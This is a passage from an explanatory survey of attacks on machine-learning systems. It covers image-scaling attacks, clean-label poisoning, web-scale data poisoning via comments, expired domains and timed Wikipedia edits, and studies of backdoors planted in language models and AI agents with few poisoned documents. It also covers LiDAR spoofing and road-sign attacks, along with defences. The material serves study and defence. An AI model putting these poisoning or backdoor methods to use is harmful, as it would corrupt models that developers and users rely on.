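A person would notice that a third of the row had turned dark. In a two-dimensional image with the same layout in both directions, the attacker would change only a third of the pixels in a third of the rows, or one pixel in nine. Larger images hide the attack better. If β is the ratio of the original width to the final width, and σ is the width of the scaling method's window, the share of pixels that affect the scaled image is at most (σ/β)². For an image 10 times as wide and high as the model's input, a window of width 2 uses at most 4% of the pixels.

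Quiring and colleagues showed attack images to 36 people. The participants missed most of the attacks on OpenCV and TensorFlow, two common software libraries, when the original image was more than five times the final size in both width and height.

Attackers can discover the scaling method through query access alone. Xiao and colleagues made test images that each hid four animals, each visible only under one combination of scaling method and size. If a service returned the label "zebra", for example, the attacker knew which combination it used. The researchers needed 150 images to cover 100 sizes and six methods. They then prepared 935 pictures of other things that would look like a sheep once scaled down. Image services from Baidu, Aliyun and Tencent classified every one as a sheep or goat.

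Image scaling can also hide poisoned training data. *Backdooring and Poisoning Neural Networks with Image-Scaling Attacks* (2020) describes images in which a backdoor pattern becomes visible only after scaling. A person who checks the full-size image would find nothing wrong with it or its label. Showing reviewers the image at the model's input size would reveal the pattern.

Changing the scaling method is a more direct defence. Area scaling makes the attacker alter so many pixels that the hidden image shows at full size, but it doesn't remove all traces of an attack. In the example, the outputs are 120 and 160 instead of 200, and Quiring and colleagues found that such traces could still lead to a wrong classification. They therefore proposed replacing each pixel that the scaling method uses with the median of its neighbours, leaving out any neighbours that the method also uses. In the example,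 every remaining neighbour has a brightness of 200, so both outputs are 200 again. An attacker would have to change about half of the neighbours to control the median.

A system's exposure to image-scaling attacks depends on its software. Xiao and colleagues found the default scaling methods vulnerable in all three frameworks they tested. *Downscaling Attack and Defense* (2020) concludes that only some popular platforms are vulnerable by default and that the attacks are easy to detect and defeat. Part of the difference comes from the scaling library. Pillow, for instance, widens its bilinear window for larger images, and participants in Quiring and colleagues' study always spotted attacks on that method. Pillow's nearest-pixel method lacks this protection.

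Detection has also improved. *On the Detection of Image-Scaling Attacks in Machine Learning* (Quiring, Müller and Rieck, 2023) describes methods that reliably detected attacks that replaced the whole scaled image, even when the attacker knew about the defence. In 2020, Konrad Rieck said in a TU Braunschweig statement that nobody had yet reported a real attack of this kind.

### Feature collision

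Neural networks that classify images compute most of their features internally. Each layer transforms the output of the one before, and the last layer uses the result to choose a class. In *Poison Frogs!*, Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018) used these internal features for a clean-label attack on one chosen image.

The attacker starts with a target image *t* that they want the model to misclassify and a base image *b* from the class they want it to choose. They then look for a poisoned image *p*:

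*p* = the image *x* that minimises ‖f(*x*) − f(*t*)‖² + β‖*x* − *b*‖²

Here f(*x*) is the list of internal features just before the last layer. The first term brings the poison close to the target in feature space, the second keeps it looking like the base image, and β controls the balance between them. The attacker alternates between a small step that moves the poison's features closer to the target's and a step that moves its pixels back towards the base image.

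If the base is a dog and the target is a fish, the poison still looks like a dog, so an honest labeller labels it a dog. Training then moves the model's decision boundary so that the poison falls on the dog side. The target fish has almost the same internal features as the poison, so the model tends to classify it as a dog too. The attack is triggerless because the attacker never has to alter the target image.

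The attack worked best against transfer learning, in which a developer takes an existing network, keeps its internal layers fixed and trains only the last one. The attacker can often download the same network and calculate f exactly. In a test with dogs and fish, Shafahi and colleagues added one poisoned image to a training set of 1,800 and succeeded with all 1,099 targets they tried, while overall accuracy hardly changed.

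A network is harder to attack when all of it is trained, because its internal features change during training and can separate the poison from the target. Against such a network, Shafahi and colleagues used about 50 poisoned images and blended a faint copy of the target into each. The attack succeeded a little more than half the time.

In *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?* (2021), Schwarzschild, Goldblum and colleagues later compared poisoning attacks under common conditions and found that success depended heavily on details of the victim's training. Feature collision became much less reliable when the developer used ordinary data augmentation, which randomly crops and flips images during training. These changes move the poison's features away from the target's, so the attack can fail even when the attacker knows the original network exactly.

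## Raw data: poisoning records before they are processed

An attacker who can write only to the raw data has less control than one who can write to the training set, and may know little about how the developer filters and selects records. But strangers can often supply raw records. Developers train language and image models largely on web pages, and many of those pages accept comments or edits from anyone.

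A web author cannot access the developer's storage. However, some public datasets store only a list of web addresses, so anyone who controls a listed page can change the corresponding record.

### From raw record to training example

To build a training set for a language model, developers usually start from a crawl, a bulk copy of web pages. Software extracts each page's main text, keeps text in the languages the developer wants, discards pages that break simple rules about length or repetition, and removes near-duplicates. Many developers also use a small model to score the quality of the remaining text.

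*Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) estimated how often a planted comment would survive these steps. The researchers replaced the real comments with planted ones on pages from Common Crawl, a public web archive, then ran the pages through the filters used to build Dolma 3, an open training dataset.

| Step | Share that gets through |
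|---|---|
| The page has comments | 3.4% |
| Text extraction keeps the comment | 71.9% |
| Rules on length, repetition and web address | 28.8% |
| English-language filter | 40.4% |
| Quality filter | 47.1% |

Multiplying these figures gives 0.13%. An attacker would have to try about 187,000 randomly chosen pages to get 250 poisoned documents into the training set. Most attempts would fail because the page has no comments, but an attacker can see this before trying to post. By skipping those pages, the attacker would need only about 6,300 comments.

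The estimate comes from a single pipeline and doesn't account for moderators or spam protection, because the researchers posted nothing on live websites. Planted comments had little effect on whether a page passed the filters. Pages with their original comments passed the last three steps 7.2% of the time, compared with 5.5% for pages with planted ones, a difference Graf and colleagues don't consider significant. Planted advertisements were much less likely to end up in the data, because Common Crawl saves each page before its advertisements load.

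Removing duplicates made no difference in this test, presumably because each comment was on a different page. It is a bigger obstacle for someone who publishes the same document many times, since they have to vary the wording. Some developers also have a language model rewrite web text before training. Rewriting removed planted gibberish and repeated instructions, but left the meaning of about two thirds of the planted claims intact.

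Sampling can weaken a poison further. If a developer keeps a random tenth of the available documents, about 25 of 250 poisoned ones remain. But developers also give extra weight to sources they trust, so a poisoned encyclopedia article may count for more than a poisoned comment.

Labelling is an obstacle for anyone attacking a malware detector, as the worked example with the honest labeller showed. The first stage of training a language model mostly has no separate labelling step. The model learns to predict the next word of a text, so whoever writes the text supplies both the input and the answer.

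Most of these filters check a document's form and can miss errors in its content. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested the output of Poison Fountain, a service that opponents of AI use to feed faulty text and program code to crawlers. About two thirds of the code samples contained invented facts, misused functions or broken logic. Even so, 93.6% passed a public set of filters for code, close to the 95.0% for real code. The researchers also tested pages from crawler traps, which generate endless text to waste a crawler's time. Only 16.4% of these pages passed filtering at first, but 91.9% passed after the researchers added a full stop to the end of each paragraph.

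### One source can reach many models

A poisoned raw record remains each time the training set is rebuilt, and if it is on the web, it can reach many developers at once. Graf and colleagues report that Common Crawl supplies 97% of the documents available in Dolma 3 and all of those in two other open datasets, FineWeb and DCLM.

Zhang and colleagues found 564 distinct documents in Common Crawl from three poisoning or trap sites whose addresses people had disclosed on Reddit. One page from a crawler trap called Nepenthes, which Common Crawl captured in early 2025, had also passed into FineWeb. Planted text has reached data that people train on, but the study doesn't show that it changed any model, and a single page probably wouldn't.

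AdNews reported in *Poison groups are ‘lobotomising’ AI systems* (2026) that coordinated misinformation once led DuckDuckGo's AI search summary to repeat a false claim that Donald Trump had died of rabies. A search summary can pick up such a claim from pages it retrieves when someone asks a question, so the incident isn't evidence of poisoned training data.

### Expired web addresses

An attacker who plants comments can't be sure that a crawler will find them or that a developer will keep them. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) describes two ways to remove that uncertainty.

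The first attack targets image datasets that are too large or too legally awkward to share as files. Their maintainers instead publish a list of image addresses with captions, and each user downloads the images. Some of the domains in those addresses later expire, and anyone who buys one can serve different images to everyone who downloads the dataset from then on. Carlini and colleagues call this split-view poisoning, because the maintainer and the user see different content at the same address.

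| Dataset | Released | Images | On expired domains | Minimum share for sale for $1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PubFig | 2010 | 60,000 | 6.48% | 0.32% |
| VGG Face | 2015 | 2.6 million | 3.70% | 0.17% |
| CC-3M | 2018 | 3.3 million | 1.04% | 0.08% |
| LAION-400M | 2021 | 408 million | 0.71% | 0.05% |
| COYO-700M | 2022 | 747 million | 1.51% | 0.10% |

For $60, an attacker could have controlled 0.01% of LAION-400M, which is still about 41,000 images. Older lists tend to be more exposed, but new ones are vulnerable too. On the day COYO-700M came out, an attacker could already have bought control of 0.1% of it for under $1,000, because collecting the addresses had taken nearly a year.

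The attacker can't change the captions, so they need expired addresses whose captions already suit the attack. Carlini and colleagues tested this on their own copy of LAION-400M. They replaced 1,000 images, about 0.00025% of the total, chosen from domains that would have cost a total of at most $1,000. The model they trained on the altered copy misclassified a chosen image as intended in 60% of cases. In a second test, they tried to get a chosen image flagged by a filter for unsafe pictures and succeeded more than 90% of the time.

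People were still downloading even the older datasets. The researchers bought six expired domains for each dataset they monitored and recorded more than 800 downloads that they could have poisoned. They also searched two datasets for signs that someone had already carried out such an attack and found none.

### Edits timed to a snapshot

The second method targets Wikipedia, where editors often reverse vandalism within minutes. Developers train on snapshots of the site, which Wikipedia produces twice a month. A snapshot that captures a bad edit keeps it even if an editor reverses it on the site soon afterwards.

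The snapshot software goes through the articles in a fixed order and at a fairly steady pace. If it reached an article nine hours into the last run, it will probably do so again in the next. An attacker can therefore edit an article shortly before the software arrives, leaving little time for anyone to reverse the edit. Carlini and colleagues' predictions of the arrival time were usually within about 30 minutes of their best estimate of the true time. They also found that about a third of reversals took more than an hour.

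From these figures they estimated that an attacker could get malicious edits into 6.5% of English Wikipedia's articles. They call their timing assumptions conservative, but expect account blocks and editing limits to keep a real attacker well below that figure. Of the 35 other language editions they studied, 22 were easier to poison than the English one, largely because smaller editions have more predictable snapshots. The researchers used only past edits and changed no articles.

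### How many documents a backdoor needs

The value of this access depends on how much data an attacker must poison to affect a large model. Researchers used to express that amount as a percentage of the training data. In *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024) poisoned 0.1% of the data for pretraining, the first and largest stage of a language model's training. Three of their four attacks still had a measurable effect after post-training, the stage that turns the model into a helpful assistant. The simplest attack, which made the model produce gibberish, required only 0.001%.

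If attackers always had to poison the same percentage of the training data, attacks would become harder as training sets grew. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. They trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch, each on about 20 tokens (words or parts of words) per parameter. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double that amount.

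The researchers mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training data to create a backdoor that would make the model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. Each document contained ordinary text, then the trigger phrase, then random tokens. The attack failed with 100 documents, but 250 were enough for every model size tested.

Those 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens. For the smallest model, which learned from 12 billion tokens, that is

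420,000 / 12,000,000,000 = 0.0035%

The last column of the table shows how many documents the attacker would need if the share had to stay at 0.0035%.

| Model size (parameters) | Training tokens | Share made up by 250 documents | Documents needed for 0.0035% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% | 250 |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.0011% | 833 |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% | 2,917 |
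| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% | 5,417 |

At the older benchmark of 0.1%, the attacker would need about 155,000 documents of this length for the largest model. A fixed count helps attackers as training sets grow, because a larger set draws on more places where they can plant text but doesn't require them to plant more.

Souly and colleagues point out that larger models learn from fewer examples, which could make up for the greater dilution. Another likely reason is that clean text almost never contains the trigger phrase, so training on more of it does little to make the model unlearn the response. The researchers also suspect that a model needs a certain number of successive updates on poisoned data. When they put many poisoned examples into each update, the attack needed more examples in total.

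The same pattern appeared in fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further on a smaller dataset. The attack needed about the same number of poisoned examples whether the dataset had 1,000 clean examples or 100,000.

The fixed count applies to backdoors, not to general damage. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, measured how much worse models became at predicting clean text as the poisoned share ε of their training data grew. This damage roughly followed *C*ε<sup>*a*</sup>, where *C* and *a* depend on the model's size and training time. If *a* were 0.5, for example, ten times as much clean data would reduce the damage from the same amount of poison by a factor of about three.

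Souly and colleagues tested only simple backdoors, such as producing gibberish or switching from English to German, and say that more complex behaviour may need more data. *SilentCall* (2026) supports this with 161 fine-tuning runs on a 4-billion-parameter model, using a backdoor meant to make an AI agent secretly use its software tools. The number of poisoned examples again mattered more than their share of the data, but no run with fewer than 750 succeeded, and success became common only from about 1,000.

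### Whether the poison survives later training

The study by Souly and colleagues also leaves open whether a backdoor from pretraining would survive realistic post-training. In their tests, further training on clean text slowly weakened the language-switching backdoor. Studies from 2026 give conflicting answers.

Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, poisoned 0.1% of a pretraining set of 100 billion tokens and then used only clean data to turn the models into agents that operate a computer. The backdoor was meant to make the agent carry out a harmful action. When the trigger was text that occurs naturally in a user's request, the largest model carried out the action at least once in 32 attempts on 92.7% of test prompts, compared with 51.9% for a medium-sized model and 13.1% for the smallest. Even with the largest model, a rare trigger, which the attacker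 has to plant where the agent will read it, worked on only 10.5% of prompts.

These results required far more than 250 poisoned documents. At a poisoning rate of 0.1%, the training set contained about 500,000 poisoned documents. With 2,500, the rare trigger still worked on 1.4% of prompts, but that figure comes from a single training run. The largest model had 4 billion parameters, so the effect on much bigger models can only be extrapolated.

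Graf and colleagues found the opposite trend with size when they planted a preference for one company over its rival. In their largest model (1.3 billion parameters), poison at 0.1% made the model favour the attacker's choice 19 percentage points more often. Clean fine-tuning reduced the difference to 2.6 points, whereas the smallest model still showed a difference of 7.4 points. This may be because a preference shows up in ordinary answers, which post-training changes, while a backdoor stays inactive until its trigger appears.

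Backdoors don't always survive later training, though. In *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026), clean training on human preferences deactivated a backdoor planted during earlier fine-tuning. Both the backdoor and the preference data concerned how the model answered harmful requests. Hu and colleagues used similar preference data with almost no effect on their backdoor, perhaps because their backdoor concerned computer commands instead.

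If poison can survive post-training, the risk again depends on how many poisoned documents a filter misses. A filter that removed 90% of 2,500 poisoned documents would leave 250, enough to plant the gibberish backdoor. In Hu and colleagues' experiments, the most effective poison was ordinary prose, with no unusual formatting for a filter to detect. They therefore recommend checking an agent's actions before it carries them out, whatever the developer does to clean the data.

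### Content hashes

The simplest defense against split-view poisoning is a cryptographic hash, a short code that is calculated from a file and changes if any part of the file changes. The maintainer publishes a hash for each image, and the user's software discards any image that no longer matches its hash. Six datasets added hashes after Carlini and colleagues contacted their maintainers. The researchers also added a hash-checking option to the download tool that made about three quarters of the requests they had recorded.

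The check rejects harmless changes along with malicious ones. Of the 3.3 million images in CC-3M, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million matched the originals. Many websites resize or recompress their pictures, so a strict check would discard over 60% of the images still online. A perceptual hash, which tolerates small changes, would keep more of them, but attackers can design images to fool it. Neither kind of hash helps if the image was already poisoned when the maintainer first recorded its hash.

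### Randomized and delayed snapshots

Wikipedia could make its snapshots harder to predict by visiting articles in random order. Carlini and colleagues calculate that if a snapshot took 24 hours, and editors needed 2.5 hours on average to find a malicious edit, about 90% of articles would be safe from an edit made at a random time. An attacker with many accounts could still repeat the edit each time editors reversed it.

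Another option is to delay each snapshot and apply the corrections that trusted moderators make in the meantime. Editors reverse about half of malicious edits within five minutes and 90% within a day, so a one-day delay would reduce the share left in the snapshot from 50% to 10%. Both measures depend on someone noticing the edit. Attackers could target articles that few people read or editions with few moderators, or make changes that look correct to a person but still affect a model.

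### Signed provenance and government guidance

In May 2025 the US National Security Agency published *AI Data Security*, guidance on these risks, with the FBI, the US cybersecurity agency CISA and agencies in Australia, New Zealand and the UK. It recommends hashes, safer snapshots and signed provenance, a protected record of where data came from and who changed it. Under the guidance, developers should digitally sign the original data, have each person sign their own changes, and keep the history in a log that allows additions but no deletions or edits. If the database fails its check before a training run, they should stop the run and look for the alteration.

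This protects well against an intruder who changes records in a company's data lake. It protects much less against a legitimate supplier of bad data, since a signature shows who provided a record, not whether it is accurate. The guidance also calls for suppliers to certify that their data contains no known compromised material, but this certification can't cover poison nobody has discovered yet.

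Web crawls are harder to protect because they have no trusted original to compare with and no moderators. The agencies suggest relying on agreement between sources, for example by accepting an image and its caption only if they appear together on many websites. An attacker would then have to poison many sites, but the developer would also lose accurate material that appears only once. According to the guidance, organizations that can't check web-crawled data properly should avoid it for now.

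The agencies' suggestion to add clean data to "outnumber" the poisoned examples, provided there are few of them, now looks weaker. Five months after they made it, Souly and colleagues showed that backdoors can work even when clean data outnumbers poisoned data by hundreds of thousands to one. More clean data may still limit general damage of the kind Halder and colleagues measured.

Graf and colleagues propose defenses against poisoning through comments. Developers could remove comments before extracting a page's text, give less weight to pages that let anyone post, or compare successive crawls and treat newly added comments as riskier. Website owners could limit how often people post and require them to log in. An attacker could still publish poisoned pages on their own website, as the operators of crawler traps do.

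## Sensors: changing what the system measures

An attacker with sensor data access can influence the model only by changing something the system observes, such as a road sign, a radio signal or their own phone. Any change has to remain effective after both the sensor's measurement and the usual preprocessing.

An attacker who can only change what a sensor measures cannot use some attacks that work when the data is altered on a computer. *Investigating the significance of adversarial attacks and their relation to interpretability* (Ozbulak, Vandersmissen and colleagues, 2021) studied a home radar that recognises hand gestures. Its model expects 50 radar frames, so the software fills up shorter recordings with a standard frame. Altering only these filler frames was enough to change the model's answer. Someone gesturing in front of the radar cannot alter them, because the software adds them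 after the measurement.

### Averaging over viewing conditions

Measurements of the same object also vary. A car's camera records a road sign at different distances, angles and light levels, so a pattern that fools the model in one image may fail in the next. *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples* (2017) notes that attacks computed for a single image stop working when the viewpoint changes, and proposes optimising the average result over many random transformations.

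Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, applied a similar idea to stickers on road signs. Their attacker looks for a pattern δ that will

minimise λ‖M·δ‖ + N(δ) + the average over *i* of J(f(x<sub>i</sub> + T<sub>i</sub>(M·δ)), y\*)

- x<sub>i</sub> is one of many images of the sign at different distances and angles and in different light. Some are real photographs and others are computer variations on them.
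- M is a mask that confines the pattern to chosen parts of the sign, and T<sub>i</sub> turns and scales the pattern to fit image *i*.
- f is the model, y\* is the class the attacker wants, and J measures how far the model's answer is from that class.
- N(δ) penalises colours that a printer can't reproduce, and λ controls how strongly the attacker prefers a small pattern.

Suppose an attacker compares three patterns at three distances, and a pattern works whenever J is below 1.

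| Pattern | J at 5 metres | J at 15 metres | J at 30 metres | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.1 | 2.0 | 3.0 | 1.70 |
| B | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.80 |
| C | 0.1 | 0.1 | 2.0 | 0.73 |

An attacker who tests only at 5 metres might choose A, which fails at the other two distances. Averaging over all three distances rules A out, but it favours C over B, even though only B works at every distance. C would be a bad choice against a car that needs to read the sign correctly only once.

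### Road signs

Eykholt and colleagues tested their stickers on two sign classifiers that they had trained themselves. Black and white stickers on a real stop sign made one classifier misclassify it as a "speed limit 45" sign in all 15 combinations of distance and angle. The researchers then drove towards the sign at up to 20 miles per hour, filming with a smartphone, and the attack succeeded in 84.8% of the frames they sampled. On the other classifier, it succeeded in 80% of the stationary tests and 87.5% of the sampled frames.

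These experiments favoured the attacker. The researchers knew each model's parameters, and they cropped every image by hand so that the sign filled it in the expected way. With partly random crops, the attack's average success rate fell to 70% on one classifier and 60% on the other. A car also has to find the sign in the scene before classifying it.

*Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) reported the first successful physical attack on a commercial car's sign recognition. In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (2024), Wang, Xie and colleagues tested three published methods of hiding a sign from recognition systems, including the one by Eykholt and colleagues, on four vehicle models from 2023 and 2024. They didn't know the cars' software, so they prepared the patterns on two public sign-recognition models.

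Of the 30 combinations of attack, public model, vehicle and sign, 28 failed in all three runs. The other two, both involving stop signs and the same vehicle model, succeeded every time. The success rate was therefore 6.67%, compared with an average of 51.6% when the original papers tested the same attacks on models other than those used to prepare them.

Wang and colleagues think that a form of memory in the cars explains part of this gap. They showed each car a sign for one to three seconds, hid it for up to a minute, and then drove past the place where it had been. Three of the four car models still displayed the sign. To hide a sign from such a car, a pattern has to work at every moment when the car might detect the sign. A pattern that works with 90% probability at each of ten independent moments has only a 0.9<sup>10</sup> ≈ 35% chance of working at all ten.

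Memory has the opposite effect on fake signs, which have to fool the car only once. A fake that works with 10% probability at each of the ten moments registers at least once 65% of the time, if the moments are independent. Real moments aren't, because consecutive frames look alike, but the two attacks still differ in difficulty. When Wang and colleagues recalculated earlier results to allow for memory, some success rates of 50% to 90% fell to 6.6% or less, even for attackers who knew the model.

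Memory can't be the whole explanation, because the one vehicle without it resisted every attack and the vehicle that the stickers fooled had it. Differences between the public models and the cars' own software probably matter at least as much. The tests also took place in sunshine at 5 miles per hour, with attacks that the researchers had to rebuild because nobody had released the original code.

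### Laser ranging

Many self-driving vehicles also use LiDAR, which measures distances by timing reflected laser pulses. An attacker at the roadside can aim a laser at the sensor to add false points or suppress real ones. Until recently, researchers had shown this only at short range and at 5 km/h or less.

Sato, Suzuki and colleagues (2025), in *On the Realism of LiDAR Spoofing Attacks against Autonomous Driving Vehicle*, built a device that finds a LiDAR sensor with an infrared camera and keeps a laser trained on it from up to 110 metres away. Against a car travelling at 60 km/h, their attack hid an object at least 96% of the time until the car was 20 metres away, about its braking distance at that speed. In a separate test at 5 km/h, at night on a private road, they attacked a vehicle driven by Autoware, an open-source driving system, and it crashed into a mock car.

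Lasers can also distort a vehicle's estimate of its own position. *D-SLAMSpoof* (2026) reports nearly 100% success against three positioning algorithms in real-world trials with a small sensor rig.

### A phone that alters its own signal

In the mobile networks for which researchers defined the six levels, the attacker can be an ordinary phone. Habler and colleagues describe a phone that has an excellent connection but makes the network classify its signal as poor. The network then wastes effort on analysing the phone and moving it between cells. The attack is a loop:

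1. The phone alters its signal.
2. The base station measures the signal, and a monitoring application turns the measurements into features, such as signal strength and the phone's use of radio capacity.
3. If another application flags the phone's service as abnormal, the network predicts its service in nearby cells and decides whether to move it.
4. The phone checks which cell now serves it and alters its signal again.

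To choose each alteration, Habler and colleagues used HopSkipJump, a method from Chen, Jordan and Wainwright (2019), in *HopSkipJumpAttack*, that needs only the model's decisions. The attacker starts with the input they want to disguise and another input that already gets the wrong answer they want. They then

1. search along the line between the two inputs for the model's decision boundary, halving the interval with each query
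2. make small random changes to the point they find, to learn which direction leads deeper into the region with the desired answer
3. take a larger step in that direction, halving it if the model's answer changes back
4. search from the new point towards the original input, and repeat.

The estimate of the direction in the second step is

(1/*B*) × the sum over *b* of φ(*x* + δu<sub>b</sub>) u<sub>b</sub>

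Here *x* is the boundary point, each u<sub>b</sub> is one of *B* random directions, and δ is a small distance. φ is 1 if the model gives the desired answer and −1 if it doesn't. The average reverses the directions that don't lead to the desired answer, so it points away from the boundary.

Suppose a signal has a strength and a quality, each from 0 to 10, and the model calls it poor whenever its quality is below 5. The phone's real signal is (8, 8), and the attacker knows that (2, 2) counts as poor. The search between them ends near (5, 5), which is 4.24 units from the real signal. The attacker learns from the random changes that only quality matters, so they lower only the quality, moving to (5, 0.76), and search back towards (8, 8). This search ends near (6.76, 5), which is 3.25 units from the real signal. Another round reduces the distance to 3.08, and the smallest possible change is 3.

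Each round takes many queries. Chen and colleagues used 100 random changes in the first round and more in later ones. After 1,000 queries against a classifier of small photographs, the typical change was about a fifth as large as with an older method. A phone's record contains far fewer values than a photograph, so an attack on it may need fewer queries. But if the network took a second to answer each query, 1,000 queries would take about 17 minutes, and the phone's surroundings would have to stay the same throughout.

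### What Habler and colleagues tested

Habler and colleagues attacked one part of the system offline instead of running this loop on a network. They did so because the open-source software they used lacked the component that predicts service in nearby cells and could process only a fixed dataset. Their target was a random forest (a model that combines many decision trees) that sorts signals into excellent, good, average and poor. The data came from a simulator.

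This attacker receives better feedback than a phone would. The attacker gets the classifier's category, while a phone can detect only which cell is serving it. A phone may stay on the same cell because the classifier labeled the signal good, or because it labeled the signal poor but no nearby cell had a better one. HopSkipJump would treat both cases alike and could step in the wrong direction.

The attack also started from two signals in the training set, which a phone user can't read. A phone could instead start from its own normal signal and a deliberately weakened one. The features are a harder problem, because they include timestamps and the traffic of the whole cell, over which one phone has little control. Habler and colleagues don't say that they limited the attack to features a phone can change.

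The paper illustrates the result with one case, in which the classifier called a signal poor although the experts' thresholds rated it excellent. It gives no success rate or number of queries. The paper also argues that evasion is feasible because the categories overlap on a map of the classifier's decisions, but the map compresses many features into a few dimensions, which can make separate regions appear to overlap.

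HopSkipJump's proof of convergence doesn't apply here either, because it assumes that the model's score changes smoothly, and a random forest's score changes in jumps. The search can still work, as it does in the example above, where the boundary is a flat line like those a decision tree produces.

A simpler attack might have the same effect. If a phone can send false measurements, it could report a weak signal, and the classifier would correctly classify that record as poor. The more elaborate search is useful only if the reported signal has to stay good or the record has to pass some other check.

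Later attacks on these networks have mostly given the attacker more access. *System-level Analysis of Adversarial Attacks and Defenses on Intelligence in O-RAN* (2024) used a malicious application that altered data stored in the network's controller, and *Rogue Cell* (2025) used an untrusted cell. *Rogue Cell* also includes a table of earlier attacks, which lists phones only as a source of traffic floods. The demonstration shows that the signal classifier makes exploitable mistakes, but nobody appears to have shown that a phone could find them from outside.

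### Poisoning a system that retrains on its measurements

Habler and colleagues also describe a poisoning attack in which phones send manipulated signals that the network stores and later uses for retraining. They did not run this attack, and the version they describe is white-box poisoning, which they do not assign to phone users in their own list of attacks.

The labels are another obstacle. Habler and colleagues say the network would store its wrong classifications with the signals and learn from both. But the classifier in their demonstration learned from labels based on thresholds set by experts, so its own mistakes would not have entered the training data.

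*Poisoning Attacks on Cyber Attack Detectors for Industrial Control Systems* (Kravchik, Biggio and Shabtai, 2020) tested this kind of poisoning on data from a small water treatment plant. The attacker falsifies the readings of one water-level sensor and wants to report, for example, an almost empty tank so that the controller overfills it. To catch such attacks, a detector learns how readings normally behave and raises an alarm if its prediction errors stay above a threshold throughout a short period.

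The detector retrains on recent readings that raised no alarm, so the attacker has to gradually change what it classifies as normal. In the simpler of two methods, the attacker checks whether false readings halfway between normal ones and the planned attack would raise an alarm. If so, the attacker tries readings closer to normal. Otherwise, they send the readings, wait for the detector to retrain, and repeat the process starting from those readings.

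Suppose the detector predicts a level of 0, accepts any reading within 0.2 of its prediction, and after retraining predicts the last level it accepted. An attacker who wants it to accept a level of 1 can first send readings of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8. With a threshold of 0.1, the attacker would need nine preparatory readings instead of four. Real detectors shift less in each round because they also train on older data. The attacker in the study also had to keep normal readings from raising an alarm.

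Kravchik and colleagues tried to poison the detector so that it would miss seven attacks on the plant. The simpler method's results depended on how many consecutive readings the detector examined at once.

| Readings examined together | Attacks that succeeded | Poisoned sequences needed |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 7 of 7 | 1 to 11 |
| 10 | 6 of 7 | 1 to 31 |
| 20 | 6 of 7 | 4 to 35 |
| 30 | 6 of 7 | 5 to 39 |

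Longer sequences slowed poisoning but stopped only one attack. Lowering the threshold below a certain value made some attacks impossible. On this dataset, the researchers could lower it from the default of 0.2 to 0.05 without false alarms, but a threshold that low might cause many in a plant with noisier readings.

The attacker in these tests knew the detector's parameters and its retraining schedule. An outsider who had only tampered with a sensor would have to guess how far each step could go. The researchers had no access to the plant, so they simulated the attacks by altering recordings of normal operation.

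Sensor access could also be enough to plant a backdoor whose trigger is a physical object. Someone who can only put stickers on real signs doesn't control the labels, so they would need a clean-label attack. For example, they could put a sticker on many speed-limit signs, which a company then photographs and labels correctly for its training data. Later, they could put the same sticker on a stop sign to make the model classify it as a speed-limit sign. The model might ignore the sticker, though, because it can already recognise speed-limit signs by their numbers.

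### Checking one measurement against another

Some checks take place inside the sensor. Newer LiDARs vary the timing of their pulses, which stops attacks that need to predict when the next pulse will come. Some also use pulse fingerprinting, which accepts a reflection only if the interval between two pulses matches the one the sensor sent. Fingerprinting greatly weakened an earlier attack that flooded the sensor with rapid pulses. Sato and colleagues overcame fingerprinting by firing more than 25 times as often as the earlier attack, but only while the sensor was scanning the target, so that their laser could cool in between. Some of these pulses matched the interval by chance, and the attack removed over 96% of the points in the chosen area. A more complex fingerprint would either need more laser power, which could endanger people's eyes, or leave less power for measuring distance.

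A vehicle can also compare readings from different kinds of sensors. If the LiDAR detects an object that the camera doesn't see, the system can treat the object as suspicious. *Seeing is Deceiving* (2025) points out that this check assumes such disagreements are rare and usually mean an attack. But wet roads, glass and metal also produce false reflections, and an attacker can create similar ones with a mirror. If the system ignores every object that only the LiDAR detects, it will sometimes ignore a real one that the camera missed.

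Having both LiDAR and cameras doesn't guarantee an effective check. In *ATLAS*, Zhang, Panse and colleagues (2026) simulated LiDAR attacks on recorded drives and tested nine object detectors, including one that combines the two sensors. The table gives the range of results for four of these detectors across attack strengths.

| Detector | Hidden objects it missed | Phantom objects it accepted |
|---|---|---|
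| CenterPoint, LiDAR only, one frame | 77–100% | 10–32% |
| CenterPoint, LiDAR only, four frames | 59–94% | 12–45% |
| LoGoNet, LiDAR and camera | 68–100% | 11–37% |
| PTT, LiDAR only, 32 frames | 50–99% | 14–50% |

The camera helped LoGoNet only slightly with hidden objects and not at all with phantoms. But LoGoNet uses the camera to improve its detections and has no separate rule for rejecting objects on which the sensors disagree, so these results don't measure how well such a rule would work. The benchmark also counts an object as missed unless the detector places a box around it quite precisely, so the first column somewhat overstates how often the detector failed to notice an object at all.

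When CenterPoint compared four frames over time instead of using one, it missed fewer hidden objects but accepted more phantoms. Similarly, memory in commercial cars makes real signs harder to hide and fake ones easier to plant. Zhang and colleagues found that detectors with memory still relied mainly on the current frame. They suspect that training adds to the problem with phantoms. Developers often paste extra vehicles into LiDAR scenes to give a detector more examples, which may teach it to accept objects that a real scan could not have produced.

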